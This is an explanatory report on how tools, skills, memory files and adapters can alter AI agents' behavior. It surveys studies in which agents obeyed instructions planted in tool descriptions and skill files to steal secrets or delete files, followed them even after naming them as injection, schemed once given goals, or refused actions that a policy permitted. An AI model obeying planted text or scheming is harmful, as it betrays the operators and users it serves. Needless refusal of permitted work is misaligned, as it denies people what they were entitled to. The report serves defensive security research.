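# How third-party tools, skills, prompts and adapters can change an AI agent's behavior and goals

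## What an agent loads, and what would count as changing its goals

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools. It might read a request, search a mailbox, run a program and use the result in its next step. Most agents depend on parts that their operators did not write: tools that connect them to calendars and databases, skills (folders of instructions for one kind of task), stored prompts, files that hold the agent's memory or describe its character, and sometimes adapters, which are small files of numbers that alter the model itself. Operators install these parts much as they would install an app.

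The familiar risk from third-party components in ordinary software is hostile code. With an agent, plain text and small changes to the model's weights can also cause harm. Any component that can alter what the agent decides to do is a behavioral dependency, whether or not it contains code, so even a text file of formatting tips qualifies. Whether such a component can change the agent's goals is much less clear, and depends partly on how and when it is introduced.

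### One session, from the weights up

A small firm might run an office assistant on a model with downloadable weights. An employee asks the assistant to fill in a PDF travel form and put the trip in the calendar.

The adapter enters first, before the model has read a word. A model's weights are large matrices of numbers that training has fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves an original matrix W₀ frozen, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

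W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the change. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original. For an input x, the product Ax is a list of 16 numbers, which B turns into a mixture of 16 fixed directions. The adapter can therefore change the matrix's output only along those 16 directions, out of 4096. But it applies to every token (word or word fragment) the model processes, whatever the task.

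Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, set both the rank and α to 16, which makes the scale factor 1, and adapted seven kinds of matrix in the model. According to Lelle, people download such adapters from a public hub, merge them into the base model and deploy the result, often after little more than a quick sanity check. They can inspect an adapter's numbers but can't verify what data produced them, and after merging, the model contains only the combined matrix W for each adapted matrix, with no separate adapter.

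An agent also loads files that persist between sessions. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a documentation page for an open-source assistant, lists a typical set. Three files load in every session: AGENTS.md with operating instructions, SOUL.md with persona and boundaries, and USER.md with the user's preferences. MEMORY.md, the curated long-term memory, loads only in the main private session, and the agent reads daily logs only when it looks something up. Some researchers sort files like these into capability, identity and knowledge. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that runs several of these assistants, describes the workspace files as defining an agent's behavior.

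Products load material at different times, which matters for testing. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes Hermes, an agent whose prompt includes a snapshot of its memory from the start of the session. Anything the agent saves later goes to disk immediately but doesn't change the snapshot. If a component gets a sentence into memory mid-session, a tester who watches only that session could easily miss the effect.

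Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses a PDF skill to show how skills load in stages. At startup, the agent puts only the name and short description of each installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user message. When the travel form comes up, the model judges the PDF skill relevant and opens its main file, SKILL.md. That file refers to a second one about forms, so the model opens that too. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts the form's fields, which the agent can run without reading. The open Agent Skills standard describes the same staged loading.

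In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface for calling it. They define a tool as a single operation with no decision-making. Whoever writes a skill therefore decides when a piece of work begins and when it counts as finished, which is fairly close to writing a goal.

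The agent connects to the calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard agents use to discover, read about and call external tools. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the calendar's server, which returns each tool's name, a schema of its expected inputs and, usually, a description in ordinary language. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) explains that agent frameworks insert the description into the model's context word for word, and that the protocol doesn't limit its length or content. The model then chooses which tools to call.

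The common description of this as happening "at connection" is now only roughly right. According to the Model Context Protocol's release notes of July 2026, the protocol has dropped its opening handshake and its sessions. Each request is independent, and the agent's software may cache the tool list for a time that the server specifies. The list may also change, so an operator who read the calendar's description on installation day may not have read the one in use today.

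The agent reads more outside text as it works: tool results, documents from a server, prompt templates written by the server's author, and old log entries. Shaikh and Montaruli classify the entry points for outside text by what the model is doing when it reads the text. Tool descriptions affect how it plans, schema text affects how it fills in a call, and tool results affect what it does next.

### One stream of text

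By now the model's context contains text from the operator, the employee, the calendar's maker, the skill's author and perhaps someone who sent a meeting invitation. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens.

In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing an instruction in material that the model was only supposed to process, and the model follows it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the screening system to approve it. Programmers solved a similar-looking problem in databases by marking off user input so that the database engine can never run it as a command. David C argues that a language model has no place for such a barrier, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Training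 and labeling can make injection harder, but David C doubts that anything will rule it out.

Developers wrap text in role tags that mark it as system instructions, a user's message, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output, and they train models to give these roles different authority. The tags identify the channel the text came through but not who wrote it. For example, a skill description written by a stranger sits in the system prompt, which has the highest authority.

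Models also track the tags poorly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. In a separate test, they planted forged reasoning in prompts, then reworded it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%. So the model can tell to some extent who is speaking, but it relies largely on the style of the text, which anyone can imitate.

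Skills are also difficult to defend against because many defenses try to stop a model from obeying instructions found in data, while a skill file consists entirely of instructions that the operator wants the agent to follow. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILL-INJECT* that defenders must therefore judge whether a particular instruction is harmful, which often depends on the setting. For example, copying every edited document to an outside server is theft unless the firm has approved the server, in which case it is sound practice.

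Checking each component separately isn't enough either. A March 2026 Model Context Protocol blog post describes a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The post concludes that the risk is a property of the whole session, because users routinely mix tools from several servers.

### Three grades, illustrated with a calendar plugin

Suppose the firm's calendar plugin consists of a small program, some tool descriptions and a skill. It could go wrong in three different ways.

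In a **code compromise**, the plugin's own code does the harm, without any decision by the model. For example, an agent requests today's meetings, and the plugin returns them but also sends the firm's calendar password to a stranger. The same theft would happen with any other model, or if an employee ran the plugin by clicking a button.

In an **instructed act**, the model takes a particular harmful action because of an instruction in a component's text. For example, the program has no malicious code, but a tool description instructs the model to add an outside address to every invitation, and the model complies.

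A **changed disposition** is a shift in behavior that appears in tasks the component does not mention, or that persists in later sessions. Suppose the plugin's skill covers only meetings and encourages the agent to resolve scheduling conflicts quickly without bothering anyone. If the agent then starts paying invoices without the approval it used to ask for, its disposition has changed.

Three tests help to tell these apart.

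| | On unrelated tasks | In later sessions | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code compromise | Only if the program runs | Whenever the program runs | Stops, unless the program altered the machine |
| Instructed act | Absent, unless the text covers those tasks | Returns only if the text loads again | Stops |
| Changed disposition | Often present | Often present | May stop or continue, depending on where the change sits |

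Each test has a limitation. A description that begins "in every task" mentions every task, so a tester has to read the component first, choose work outside its scope, and run the same work on an agent without the component. Recurrence in later sessions is weak evidence of a changed disposition when the component is an identity file, because such a file is meant to load every time. The evidence is stronger if the behavior returns in a fresh session where the tester has withheld the component. A single instruction that the agent has copied into its own memory would pass that test and count as a changed disposition, though a narrow one.

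Removing a component mostly shows where the change is stored. Switching off an unmerged adapter restores the original weights W₀ exactly, but undoing a merged one requires a clean copy of the base model. Deleting a skill does not delete the notes the agent made while using it. If removing a component stops the behavior, the component was its cause, but the agent may still have had a different disposition while the component was loaded. To tell whether a plugin's code or its text causes a behavior, a tester can replace the code with a harmless stand-in and leave the descriptions unchanged.

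### Is a goal from the context the agent's own?

A reasonable objection to the third grade is that if a goal comes from a text file and disappears when the file is removed, perhaps the agent never had that goal.

On this view, the agent is its weights, which the plugin has not changed. Training made the model ready to take up goals it finds in its context, and the plugin merely used that readiness. *Institutional AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction between backdoors in the weights, which require someone to edit parameters, and in-context scheming, in which a model adopts a goal from its prompt or situation and covertly pursues it.

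*SchemeArena* (2026) provides some experimental support. It reports tests of agents under four conditions: no added goal or pressure, pressure alone, a long-term goal alone, and both. Adding an explicit goal sharply raised the rate of scheming, to between 74% and 81% for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now old models. Most of the scheming depended on the goal in the prompt, as the first view would predict, but some occurred with no added goal or pressure, so the context cannot be the whole explanation.

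The rival view is that goals belong to the model together with its context, because nobody deploys bare weights. That combination reads the mail and pays the invoices, and if it reliably pursues something, that is its goal. Philosophers asking who or what might have a mind or welfare have reached a similar position. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory threads of conversations. He credits these entities with "quasi-desires", a term meant to leave open whether they have real minds. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarize why Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single character fits it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) takes an agent's autobiographical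 self as its unit of study and proposes to test how that self changes when someone modifies its memory, moves it or branches it. Arguments about minds and welfare apply only partly to plugin security, but if a thread or a remembered self is what has goals, a memory file is part of it.

Weights and context are hard to treat separately, because changes to either can have similar effects inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin review work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues found these directions by comparing activations when a prompt called for a trait with activations when a prompt suppressed it. The same directions also predicted how narrow fine-tuning would shift the model's personality. Beckmann and Butlin add that a simple LoRA adapter can learn to apply a constant push along such a direction.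 A prompt and an adapter can therefore shift the model's activations in the same way, though only the adapter changes the weights. They differ mostly in how long the change lasts and how hard it is to undo.

Still, the word "goal" can lead people to read too much into an agent's behavior. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They argue that those studies attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdote and lacked a strong theory. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the word more modestly, treating goals as a way to explain and predict behavior. It checks whether a goal attribution holds by changing the agent's environment. In its grid-world tests, the agent coped with changes that kept the difficulty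 the same, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals still affected it. A tester can apply the same standard to the calendar plugin by saying "the agent now favors speed over approval" only if that description predicts what the agent does on new tasks.

The two views call for different tests. If the weights are the agent, the developer can test the model once, measure how readily it adopts goals from planted text, and expect the result to hold wherever the model is used. If the agent is the model plus its context, the operator has to test the assembled system and repeat the tests when a component changes. The testing burden grows quickly, because 20 optional components allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and a server can revise a tool description the day after the tests end. The second view seems more relevant to an operator deciding whether to install the plugin, since the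 assembled agent will handle the invoices. But a developer can't test every assembly, and a measure of how readily the bare model adopts goals from text is probably the most useful result it can provide.

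## Experiments with instructions planted in tool descriptions and skill files

The most direct way to test an assembled agent is to give it one malicious component and watch what it does. Since 2025, researchers have run tens of thousands of such trials, usually by putting a hostile instruction in a tool's description (tool poisoning) or in a skill file. They report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker got the intended result. Researchers define success differently, so the rates are hard to compare across studies.

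### From intended calls to confirmed theft

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test. The researchers wrote poisoned tools and placed them alongside 353 genuine tools from 45 live MCP servers, producing 1,312 test cases. In a typical case, the agent receives an ordinary request, such as creating a file, while its context also contains a poisoned tool's description. The attack succeeds if the agent uses a genuine tool to do something harmful, such as reading a private key. The poisoned tool itself never runs, so restricting its permissions would not help.

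The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The 20 "agents" were 16 models, four of which Wang and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning. The most effective attacks changed a detail of what the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused more often than any other model, did so in under 3% of cases. Attacks failed mostly because the model ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of failures, the agent tried to call the poisoned tool itself, which counts as a failed attack in the scoring but would still concern many operators.

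These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues tested models that mostly date from 2024 and early 2025, gave each one a single turn, and counted the tool calls it wrote. They did not check whether those calls would have caused harm.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, the software layer between a model and its tools, for a total of 9,720 combinations. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain interface, included as a baseline. In each run, the agent connected to a legitimate server with five working tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tools. The agent's folder contained a planted secret. The attacker wanted data sent to an address that belonged to a decoy web server, which logged every request.

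This setup distinguishes attempted thefts from completed ones. A transcript check looks for the decoy's address or the secret in the calls that the agent dispatched. The decoy's log shows whether a request arrived and whether it carried the secret. A call that the model wrote but the framework never dispatched doesn't count as a success.

Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 scored runs (22.9%), not counting errors and unsupported combinations. In 1,371 of the successful attacks, the agent dispatched a harmful call but nothing reached the decoy. In 487, a request reached the decoy without the secret. In the other 255, the secret arrived too, confirming theft in 2.8% of scored runs.

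The 2.8% figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the runs where nothing arrived, the agent had called a tool on the malicious server, but Shaikh and Montaruli had built those tools only to record the call and return a canned reply. A real attacker would own that server and could make the tool work. In another 290 runs, the agent read the planted file but didn't send it anywhere. The results are stable, with a second full run giving the same verdict for 93.5% of combinations.

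The frameworks made little difference on average. Nine of them had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 had any deliberate check on what a tool description contains. (The vendors who received reports about this rejected them, and a simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli wrote caught fewer than half of the scenarios.) The three outliers have mechanical explanations:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of the scenarios before the model read anything.
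- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model asked for it.
- smolagents (34.4%) shows tools to the model as pieces of Python code, which seems to make planted instructions more effective.

The averages hide some variation. For Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate differed by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks, so an operator shouldn't assume a model's score in one framework will hold in another.

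The choice of model mattered much more. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. The Fable 5 figure excludes runs that its provider's content filter blocked before the model answered. Counting those as successful attacks would raise it to 13.5%, although a blocked run looks more like a successful defense. Refusals had also become common in at least one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason.

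Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 runs, but in 4 of them it identified the planted text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Four runs are too few to say much about the cause, but they show that operators can't assume a model that recognizes an attack will resist it. They also count against the idea that planted text works by giving the model a new goal, since the model had just called the instruction an attack.

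### Are more capable models more susceptible?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often easier to attack, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. For example, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised the attack's success rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. Researchers reached similar conclusions with two later benchmarks.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 2,000 attack instances with working tools, and judged whether each attack succeeded by inspecting the agent's workspace afterwards. The average attack success rate was 40.35% across 12 kinds of attack, and 20.21% for instructions planted in tool descriptions. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best at completing users' tasks under attack and the most vulnerable overall. But GPT-5 was nearly as good at the tasks, and attacks on it had a below-average success rate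 of 37.17%.

The table shows a much stronger pattern than the overall averages do. It compares instructions planted in a tool's description with instructions in a tool's result that are written to look like they came from the user.

| Model | Planted in a description | Planted in a result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% |
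| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% |

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions planted in tool results, but it followed those in tool descriptions about half the time. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, so a single scale of "capability" can't explain both sets of results. One plausible explanation is that some developers had trained their models to resist instructions in tool results, the best-known route for injection, and had done less about descriptions. In this benchmark, descriptions also appear in the system prompt, which well-trained models learn to treat as a source of legitimate instructions.

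*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 245 multi-step tasks, each with one attack. The attacks succeeded between 29.8% and 48.2% of the time, depending on the model. Models that completed more of the users' tasks resisted fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.572, p = 0.041), but no model completed more than about 21% of the tasks, so the correlation covers only a narrow range of low completion rates. Reasoning models did no worse than the others, contrary to the earlier Qwen3 result. Planted text meant to redirect the agent from one tool to another succeeded 70.63% of the time, against 19.05% for other forms of tool poisoning.

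Capable models can also look vulnerable because they are better at calling tools. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker's task usually requires tool calls too. A model that is bad at calling tools will therefore fail at the attack as well as at its real work, and failing at the attack earns it a good security score.

The 2026 results from Shaikh and Montaruli don't support a general rule. Anthropic's newer models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5) all stayed below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%. But at Mistral, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Large 3. The much smaller Ministral 3 14B fell between them at 34.3%.

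Shaikh and Montaruli think that the main cause is how much each provider invested in alignment. That seems likely, but they didn't test it. They took their scenarios from published techniques, so some models may have scored low partly because they saw similar attacks in training. They also didn't measure how well each model completed its tasks without poisoning, which makes some of the low scores hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1, the clearest example, scored 3.6% here and 70.9% in MCPTox. The attacks and scoring were different, but a gap that large suggests that at least one score is a poor measure of the model's general resistance.

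The early claim was reasonable for the models it described, because a model that follows instructions better will probably also follow planted ones better unless it is trained to resist them. The claim doesn't hold as a rule for models in 2026, because at least one provider has made its models both more capable and more resistant.

### Skills that carry hostile instructions

A model can learn to notice an order to upload a file in a tool description, because tool descriptions are supposed to describe what a tool does. But an order is not unusual in a skill file, which is made up entirely of instructions.

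That rules out defenses that train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. Schmotz and colleagues add that stricter designs, which fix the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, don't work well either, because skills are meant to change the plan while the agent works.

Schmotz and colleagues planted instructions in 23 skills and paired them with ordinary user tasks, making 202 pairs. In 76 pairs, the instruction was obviously harmful, such as one to delete the user's files or encrypt them for ransom. The other 126 used instructions that could be harmful or harmless depending on the setting, such as backing up each edited document to an outside server. They ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in those companies' own coding agents, inside isolated containers. A separate language model judged the outcome from the agent's output, its files and its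 command history.

For the obvious attacks, single-run success rates ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. An attacker who publishes many skills gets more than one chance, so Schmotz and colleagues also measured the share of attacks that worked at least once in five runs, which varied the skill, the position of the instruction and the user's task. For Gemini 3 Flash, that share was 83.3%. Success depended heavily on the position of the instruction within the file and very little on the user's task.

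The attacks that depend on setting are more informative because the right response changes. Each ran with no policy, with a policy in the system prompt that permitted the action, and with one that warned against it. A good agent would follow the instruction under the permitting policy and reject it under the warning. The table shows how often agents followed the instruction, according to the paper's full results. The paper's main text gives much higher figures for the no-policy condition, from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the no-policy column is less certain than the other two.

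| Model | No policy | Permitting policy | Warning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |

No model did well at both following permissions and obeying prohibitions. Gemini 3 Flash usually accepted the permission, but it carried out more than half of the forbidden actions. Opus 4.5 obeyed the warning but refused nearly everything the operator had allowed. In one case, it completed the user's task and explained that it had mistaken the policy granting permission for part of an attack.

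This may be partly an artifact of how the policies were written, since they had a capitalized heading and a demand to comply, like many real injections. However, Schmotz and colleagues tried several other headings without much improvement. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking largely by style. An agent may distrust an operator's policy that resembles an attack, yet follow a stranger's instruction written in the calm tone of a user manual.

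Haiku 4.5's low rates may partly reflect a failure to get far enough into the tasks to act on the planted instructions, rather than caution. With no policy, it completed only about 65% of the users' tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Attack success also depended on where the harmful content sat within a skill. Putting it in an accompanying script that the skill said to run raised success on the setting-dependent attacks from 53.8% to 71.8%. The model often ran the script without reading it. Adding a hostile sentence to the skill's short description, which loads at startup, raised the average success rate across three models from 38.7% to 52.8%. Under the warning policy, the rate rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, removing most of the warning's benefit. Schmotz and colleagues kept their attacks simple, and they expect that tuning the wording to a particular model and task would make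 the attacks considerably more successful.

### Good behavior in a browser, bad behavior with a skill

The models in that benchmark date from 2025 and early 2026. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on both web pages and skills. The results give a reason to doubt that later safety training has fixed the problem.

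In the browser tests, agents carried out multi-step tasks on mock websites while hand-written attacks appeared in the pages. No attack succeeded in the 140 valid trials across both models, so the true success rate is probably below 2.6%. This count excludes a banking task that produced two apparent successes, because its correct answer changed during the experiment. The resistance seems to come from the models' training. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 ignored the attacks even when its system prompt told it to follow any notices it saw on the page. An automated attacker that changed the text after each failure also failed, though it had only five attempts per case.

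Saban then gave coding agents malicious skill files. With the same two models, the most effective attack succeeded in 40 of 40 trials on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4.

The 40 out of 40 result came from only one of the three attack methods Saban tried on Sonnet 4.6. The other two never worked, so 40 of the 120 trials succeeded overall. GPT-5.4 was more consistently vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 66.8% across six methods. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was the most vulnerable, at 88.0%, which is further evidence against the idea that more capable models are more susceptible.

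According to Saban, the results differ because researchers have attacked browser agents heavily and in public, so developers have trained against those attacks, while skills have received less attention. That is plausible, but the skill and browser attacks also differed in content and scoring. A language model scored the skill attacks, while the browser tests relied mainly on automatic detection of specific strings and actions. An equally well-constructed web page might also have succeeded.

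Still, the result resembles GPT-5's split between tool results and tool descriptions. In both cases, a model that almost never followed injected instructions in one channel often followed them in another. A claim that a model "resists prompt injection" therefore needs to specify where the injected text was. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 on skill files, so the very low attack success rates for these models on tool descriptions may not carry over.

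### Descriptions that advertise

All of the attacks so far are meant to make the agent do something specific. A tool's author can also try to make the agent favor the tool, and research on this comes closest to changing what an agent is inclined to do.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two functionally identical tools, one with an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders because models have a strong bias toward the tool listed first. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

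Adding one sentence to a tool's description, saying that it was the most effective tool and should be called whenever possible, made both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1. Claiming that the tool was actively maintained gave it a 4.28 to 1 advantage with GPT-4.1 and 1.76 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B. Other edits worked only on some models. Mentioning a famous company or person, for example, helped with GPT-4.1 but did almost nothing with Qwen2.5-7B.

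The sentence about calling the tool whenever possible is an instruction, so this is partly a mild form of tool poisoning. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested praise alone. In the main study, which fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini chose between two listings. The praise contained no orders, numbers or claims about what the tool could do. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable technical specification did about as well as a single superlative.

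Praise sometimes led the agent to a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's only defect was a numeric limit, such as too small a maximum file size, praise raised nano's choice of it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. But neither model ever chose a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language, and praise hardly ever led them to a tool that asked for data it didn't need. Praise seems to work mainly when it takes some effort to see why a tool is unsuitable, though Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, and the numeric cases cover just a few applications. Showing the limits as structured fields, with no sales text, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

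Warnings were less effective. In Wang's earlier exploratory tests on five models, a system-prompt warning about commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zong and colleagues found that a general safety prompt increased the success rate of preference manipulation by 7.34 percentage points.

Edited descriptions aren't always so effective. *BiasBusters* (2025) reports that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request, and that the same tampering could reverse a preference in one group of tools and barely change it in another. It also reports that further training on text favoring one tool made a model choose that tool more often, although the tool never became dominant. This preference is in the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on any description being present.

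### Instructed acts, and one borderline case

Nearly all of this evidence concerns actions an agent takes because it was instructed to. This includes the MCPTox cases in which one tool's description affects how the agent uses other tools, because the description contains a rule for using them. The script attacks in Schmotz and colleagues' benchmark only partly fit this pattern, because the agent follows an instruction in the skill to run a script, but the script's code then does the harm.

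None of these attack studies reports testing whether the agent's disposition had changed, either on unrelated tasks or in a later session without the component. Shaikh and Montaruli included scenarios labeled memory poisoning and cross-phase persistence, in which attacks succeeded 11.5% and 18.2% of the time, but every run was a single turn. The lack of evidence for lasting change is therefore only a weak reason to think it doesn't happen.

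Praise in a tool's description is the borderline case, but Wang's results don't show that it changes the agent's disposition. Praise gives no order, and it shifts the agent's choices across a whole class of requests, which is a preference in the ordinary sense. But the tool's description covers exactly those requests, and Wang recorded one choice per trial with the praise in view. A stronger test would delete the praise and check whether the agent still favored the tool, or whether it had begun to favor the same provider's other products.

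## Experiments with harmless skills and inherited work histories

Components can change an agent's behavior even when nobody involved means any harm. Researchers have reported this with skills that accurately describe ordinary work, and with the history of a job that one agent started and another took over.

### The same requests, with and without skills

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared agents with harmless skills to agents with none. They called a skill benign if it described a procedure for a legitimate purpose and contained no harmful aim or deliberately unsafe instruction. In one example, a user asks a household agent to microwave a cellphone. Without skills, the agent recognized the danger and refused. With a skill that gave general procedural guidance, it noted the risk but still put the phone in the microwave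 and switched it on.

They tested Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano on pairs of related requests, one benign and one harmful, from three benchmarks:

- SafeAgentBench (150 pairs) simulates household work.
- AgentHarm (101 pairs) covers tasks with online services and other tools, including fraud and cybercrime.
- LPS-Bench (65 pairs) covers longer computer tasks that use MCP tools.

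For each request, the software picked the three most relevant skills from a collection and added them to the agent's context. Everything else stayed the same, including the system prompt, tools and permissions. GPT-5.4-nano had written the skills from records of successful benign runs, using no harmful requests or outcomes and replacing names and values with placeholders.

The main measure is the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests for which the agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. An agent can break a rule without finishing the harmful task. When fixed checks were inconclusive, a language model judged the run without seeing the skills or knowing whether the agent had any.

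With skills, the agents' accuracy on benign tasks rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Their unsafe action rate also rose by 10.3 points, from 43.1% to 53.4%, with increases in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The average increase in the unsafe action rate was 15.7 points on household tasks, 9.0 on LPS-Bench and 6.1 on AgentHarm. The share of harmful tasks that the agents completed rose by 6.1 points. Skills that experts had written from scratch raised accuracy by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7, so the effect doesn't depend on something the agents learned while working.

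Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs. Of 151 harmful requests that the agent had handled without a violation, 50 led to a violation when it had skills. In 24 of those 50, the agent didn't complete the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them. With skills, 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe.

These counts match the results for Qwen3-30B alone, so they describe only that model. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because a model can respond differently when given the same request twice. In the household simulation, 28 runs turned unsafe and 5 turned safe, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. On AgentHarm, 14 turned unsafe and 6 turned safe, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

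A bigger limitation is that all five models are small and were fairly unsafe to begin with, so the results don't show how much a harmless skill would affect a frontier model of late 2026.

### Which part of a skill matters

Long prompts can degrade a model's behavior, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the relevant skills with random ones from the same collection, or with neutral text of the same length. The unsafe action rate was 43.1% with no added text, 53.4% with relevant skills, 43.4% with random skills and 39.1% with neutral text. Extra length therefore doesn't explain the rise, and random skills made almost no difference on average.

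The results behind that average differed between benchmarks. On household tasks, random skills raised the rate by about 8 points over having no skills, roughly half the effect of relevant skills, but on AgentHarm they lowered it by about 6 points. The difference may be because household tasks reuse a few basic actions, such as finding an object, so even a random household skill is partly relevant.

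Zhang and colleagues then took the skills apart, using Qwen3-30B. The table shows its unsafe action rate with each version.

| Text added to the context | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skills without the numbered steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Numbered steps only | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Original work records behind the skills | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

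Without the numbered steps, the effect disappeared on two benchmarks and shrank by more than half on the third. The original work records had much less effect than the skills, although both came from the same experience. Zhang and colleagues can't tell why, because turning a record into a skill changes its structure, wording and length at once.

Improving the skills increased unsafe actions further. On SafeAgentBench and AgentHarm, each agent attempted benign tasks while GPT-5.4-nano proposed edits to its skills, and an edit was kept only if it improved results on other benign tasks. After 100 rounds, performance on benign tasks had risen by 9.6 points, but the unsafe action rate had risen by another 4.9 points. The rate rose in all ten skill collections. A skill marketplace that ranks listings by how well they work would probably select skills in much the same way.

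### A guard that checks each action

Zhang and colleagues also tested a guard, a separate language model that reviews each tool call before it runs. The guard receives the request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed call, but not the skills, so their text can't influence it directly. If the guard blocks a call, the run ends.

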